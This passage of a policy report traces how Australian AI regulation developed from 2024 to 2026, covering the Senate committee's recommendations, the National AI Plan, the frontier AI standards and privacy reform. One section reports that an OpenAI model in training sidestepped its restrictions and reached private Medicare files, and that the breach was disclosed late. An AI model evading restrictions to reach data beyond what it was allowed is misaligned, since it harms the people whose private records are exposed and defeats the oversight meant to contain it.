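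The only listed connection to CAIDE is a keynote given there by Joe Longo, then chair of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator. Longo appeared before the committee on 21 May 2024 and tabled four documents, including the keynote and two of Longo's other speeches. The committee dates the keynote to 17 April, but ASIC and CAIDE both date it to 16 April, which is probably right.

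Longo's (2024) speech, *Technology in the professional toolkit*, has little to do with the guardrails. Longo was talking to lawyers about their own use of technology. Longo disputed the common complaint that law cannot keep up, pointing out that lawyers had adapted an old doctrine about interfering with someone's livestock for use against email spammers. Longo thought language models could help with research and document review, but that they lacked judgement and that lawyers who relied on them unchecked could damage public trust in the courts. Longo advised lawyers to be curious about the technology and sceptical of its output.

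Longo mentioned that ASIC's warnings about AI concerned firms that adopted it without proper controls, but did not discuss what law Australia should pass. The views were Longo's, and CAIDE provided the platform. This is evidence that CAIDE could attract a senior regulator, but not that it advised the Senate.

### The committee's recommendations and the dissent

The committee made thirteen recommendations in November 2024, and the first three dealt directly with the department's proposal. Recommendation 1 was for new, dedicated legislation covering the whole economy, in line with option 3. Recommendation 2 was to define high-risk uses by principles and supplement them with a non-exhaustive list of specific uses. Under Recommendation 3, that list would explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

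Combining principles with a list is sensible. A recruitment company could see from the list that its CV scanner was covered, while the principles would cover uses that nobody had thought to list. Recommendation 3 fits this approach less well, because a language model is not a use. The department had treated uses and models separately because a general-purpose model's risks do not depend on one intended purpose. In practice, though, the committee and the department had much the same aim of bringing these models under the guardrails.

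In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the Coalition, then the federal opposition, disagreed with much of this. They considered an AI Act a last resort, suitable only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They cited finance, governance and technology industry bodies that had pointed to existing regulation, and argued that an Act would hold back private-sector productivity when growth was already weak. They also opposed Recommendation 5, under which the definition of high-risk AI would clearly include uses that affect people's rights at work, because they thought it would burden harmless workplace tools.

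McGrath and Reynolds's test for an AI Act is reasonable, but the department had already identified a gap that might meet it, which is that existing laws often do not apply to developers before a product is on the market. McGrath and Reynolds did not explain how amendments would close that gap. They also accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since January, even though the department had published the proposals paper in September and they were discussing one of its options.

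On Recommendations 2 and 3, the two senators argued that a list would be redundant if the principles were robust enough to capture every high-risk use. Such principles would cover everything on the list, but without the list, businesses would have to work out for themselves whether the principles applied to them.

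## What did the government adopt?

By early December 2026, Australia had no AI Act, and the ten guardrails had not become law. The government spent 2024 working towards mandatory duties for high-risk AI, then chose in December 2025 to rely on existing laws. It moved back towards mandatory rules in 2026, but mainly for companies that develop frontier AI. Privacy reform has got furthest. Parliament passed a first set of changes in 2024, including a duty to disclose automated decisions, which begins on 10 December 2026.

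### From guardrails to guidance

In its interim response of January 2024, the government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but did not commit to legislating them. It also said it would develop a voluntary safety standard with industry and leave most low-risk uses alone. Geoff Webb, a data scientist quoted in Monash University's *Monash expert* (2024), thought the response struck "a measured balance".

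The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, alongside the proposals paper. Husic said in the release about both documents that Australians wanted stronger protections on AI and that the government had listened (Australian Government, 2024). Like the proposals paper, the standard had ten guardrails. The first nine closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, but the tenth was a request for organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, rather than the conformity assessment required in the mandatory version.

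A company that followed the voluntary standard would have done most of the preparation for the proposed law. But the two were very different for people affected by a company's decisions. If a lender ignored the standard and its tool wrongly rejected a loan applicant, the standard itself gave the applicant no remedy.

Mandatory guardrails were still a possibility in mid-2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Legislation and Regulation Review* (2025) described the government as considering the feedback on guardrails and its next steps. The department also wrote that the AI consultations had shown the current regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose".

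In October 2025, the National AI Centre, a government body that helps industry use AI, replaced the standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance has six practices instead of ten guardrails and comes with policy templates that a small business can edit. These changes probably made the guidance easier to use, but it no longer looked like preparation for legislation.

### The Productivity Commission's objection

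The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had argued against broad new rules. In its interim report of August 2025, it urged the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until existing law had been reviewed for gaps.

In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission estimated that AI would likely raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty. Poorly designed regulation could hold back some of that gain. The commission therefore wanted governments to use existing laws and regulators first, focus on outcomes, and write rules for a specific technology only as a last resort.

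The 4.3% is a forecast of what AI might add to the economy, not an estimate of what the guardrails would cost. It is a reason to be careful about regulation in general, but it is little help in judging any particular duty. The argument for checking existing laws first is stronger, because a government that has not finished doing so may well write new rules that duplicate them.

Treasury's review of how consumer law applies to AI offers some support for this. According to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the review found that Australians had the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones, with only minor points to clarify.

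But if each agency reviews only its own law, every agency may find its law adequate even if some developers aren't covered by any of the laws. The industry department was worried about this gap in 2024.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, does not mention the 2024 guardrails. It describes Australia's existing laws as "robust" and keeps them as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, with each regulator responsible for its own field. The government also kept the option of further regulation if existing law proved inadequate.

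The plan's main new institution for safety was the Australian AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of evaluating new AI capabilities and sharing what it learns. It studies "upstream" risks from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms to people from the model's use. The Australian Government (2026) put its funding at $29.8 million over four years and said it would not be a regulator. If the institute found a dangerous ability in a model, it could warn ministers and regulators but could not order the developer to act.

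It is unclear why the government changed course. Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as industry minister earlier in 2025, and the Productivity Commission's interim report had given ministers an economic argument for waiting. The commission's final report cannot have influenced the plan, because it cites the plan's commitment to existing laws.

### The answer to the Senate committee

The government's response to the Senate committee has a cover date of March 2026, and ministers tabled it on 1 April. They answered by theme and did not say which recommendations they accepted. The first three all fall under the part on safety and regulation, where the answers have to be inferred:

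- **Recommendation 1, a dedicated AI law for the whole economy.** The government proposed no such law. It repeated that existing laws would remain the foundation and listed privacy, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law among them. This is a refusal in substance.
- **Recommendation 2, a definition of high-risk AI using principles and a list.** The government offered neither. It did call its approach "risk-based", but it meant that it would target particular threats, such as AI-enabled crime, not that duties would rise with the risk of a system.
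- **Recommendation 3, general-purpose models on the list.** With no list, there was nothing to add them to. The AI Safety Institute would monitor and test frontier models, but the government did not propose that developers should have to submit them.

The Labor government had ended up closer to the dissenting Coalition senators, who wanted to amend existing laws first, than to the committee's majority.

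### The July 2026 framework

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national AI framework on 15 July 2026. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, and said parliament would legislate them early in 2027. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. According to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026), the office would coordinate the design of the standards across subjects including energy, copyright, education and labour rights.

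Safety was a small part of the framework at this stage. The most specific commitments were about large data centres, whose owners would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. The government also wanted artists to control whether companies trained AI on their work. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that the government would treat AI as a priority for defence and national security.

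A week later, six ministers published a separate list of safety priorities. The priority closest to CAIDE's 2023 submission was a Digital Duty of Care. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) describes it as a duty that would make AI companies build in "safety by design" and act on potential harm before it occurs. The ministers also planned to consult on further privacy reform and to look at consumer risks such as retailers using surveillance to set prices. Fraser (2026), writing for ADM+S, welcomed the "renewed energy" in AI governance. Most of the list was work already under way, and the duty of care was an older promise that still needed legislation.

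### The Medicare breach and the November announcement

In June 2026, an OpenAI model still in training sidestepped its restrictions and got into a website holding statistics from Medicare, Australia's universal health system. It reached a section containing private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff checked once a day.

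The government commissioned a rapid review that month. A joint parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, sent the prime minister its own early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

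On 10 November, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from its models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
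- allow independent evaluation of its models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the technology and the standards change.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Accepting them does not commit the government to every measure they mention. For example, the review asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, so ministers can accept that recommendation and still decide against the penalties.

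None of this was law by late November, though some coverage implied otherwise. An article by So said the government "has established" the regulator, and the headline on Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026) used the word "legislates". In the article, however, Mills puts the legislation in early 2027 and notes that the government had not yet specified the civil penalties. On the day of the announcement there was no date for introducing a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

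The joint committee published its final report later in November and made more than 40 recommendations. It supported the proposed regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government had not yet responded.

### How the frontier standards compare with the guardrails

The November standards are mandatory, as the guardrails would have been, but they cover far fewer organisations.

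| | 2024 guardrails, as proposed | November 2026 standards, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What brings them in | A high-risk use, or any general-purpose model | Developing the most technologically advanced models |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation, which the company must allow |
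| Incidents | Deployers report serious failures to the developer | Companies report to the government |
| People affected by a decision | Notice, and a way to challenge the decision | No duty among the six |
| Enforcement | Depended on which of three legal options the government chose | A dedicated regulator with significant penalties |

In the loan example, the lender and the developer of its credit-scoring tool would probably both have had duties under the 2024 proposal. Under the November standards, neither would have any unless the developer also built frontier models. Even then, the six duties would not require anyone to tell applicants about the tool or hear their complaints.

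The standards are in some ways stricter for frontier developers than the 2024 proposal. The proposal might have let a developer assess its own compliance, but the standards would require it to let outsiders evaluate its models. The security duty also covers development, which matters because the Medicare breach happened during training, before any pre-release assessment would normally take place. The reporting duty addresses OpenAI's three-month silence even more directly.

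The standards require less than the Gradient Institute wanted in 2023. A company would have to allow an evaluation, but the six duties do not include proving that a model is safe or getting approval to release it. The legislation might give the regulator the power to require approval. That power matters because evaluators who find a serious problem can do little about it if the company can release the model anyway.

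The definition of a frontier company could also cause problems. A model could stop being one of "the most technologically advanced models" when competitors release better ones, even though it is as capable as before. In 2024 the industry department asked whether to use a computing threshold, and parliament will face much the same question in 2027.

Australia may also struggle to enforce duties on companies that train their models overseas. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and wanted to attract more model training to the country. Local data centres would give the government more leverage, although it would then have a financial reason not to drive their owners away.

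### Privacy reform

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 is the main reform in this area that parliament has passed. Its changes include a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and provision for a children's online privacy code. The change most relevant to AI is the disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026.

If an organisation covered by the Privacy Act uses personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests, its privacy policy will have to describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used.

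This is useful but fairly weak. A sole trader applying for a loan could learn from the lender's policy that software scores applications and that repayment history is one of the inputs. The trader would not learn why their own application got a low score, and many applicants will never read the policy.

The Privacy Act review had also proposed a right to an explanation on request. In Recommendation 11 of the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, the Senate committee asked the government to carry out the review's recommendations on automated decisions. In its 2026 response, the government was still considering the right as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. If it creates the right only for those services, people dealing with private lenders will not benefit.

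That work began with the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients. The government accepted the commission's recommendations for a consistent legal framework, but was still developing it in July 2026.

Ministers were also still planning a second round of privacy reform that month. The 2024 Act had left out some of the review's larger proposals, including an end to the exemption for most small businesses and a requirement to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. That requirement is a broad principle of the kind CAIDE favoured.

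### CAIDE's positions and the outcomes

HSF Kramer's survey records three positions from CAIDE's 2023 joint submission. The complaint that three risk levels were too few is not one of them and should not count as a CAIDE position. A match in the table does not show that CAIDE caused the outcome. For example, many other submitters wanted preventive duties, and the government announced its frontier standards after a security breach.

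| CAIDE's position | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, principles-based regulation that fits existing law | Kept existing laws as the foundation and announced broad duties for frontier companies, but adopted no general principles for AI | Partly adopted |
| More urgent reform of privacy law | Passed a first round in 2024, with the disclosure duty starting on 10 December 2026; a second round is still to come | Partly adopted |
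| Duties on developers to find and reduce risks during design and development | Did not enact the guardrails for high-risk AI | Not adopted for high-risk AI in general |
| The same duties, as they apply to frontier developers | Announced mandatory standards, with legislation expected in early 2027 | Pending |
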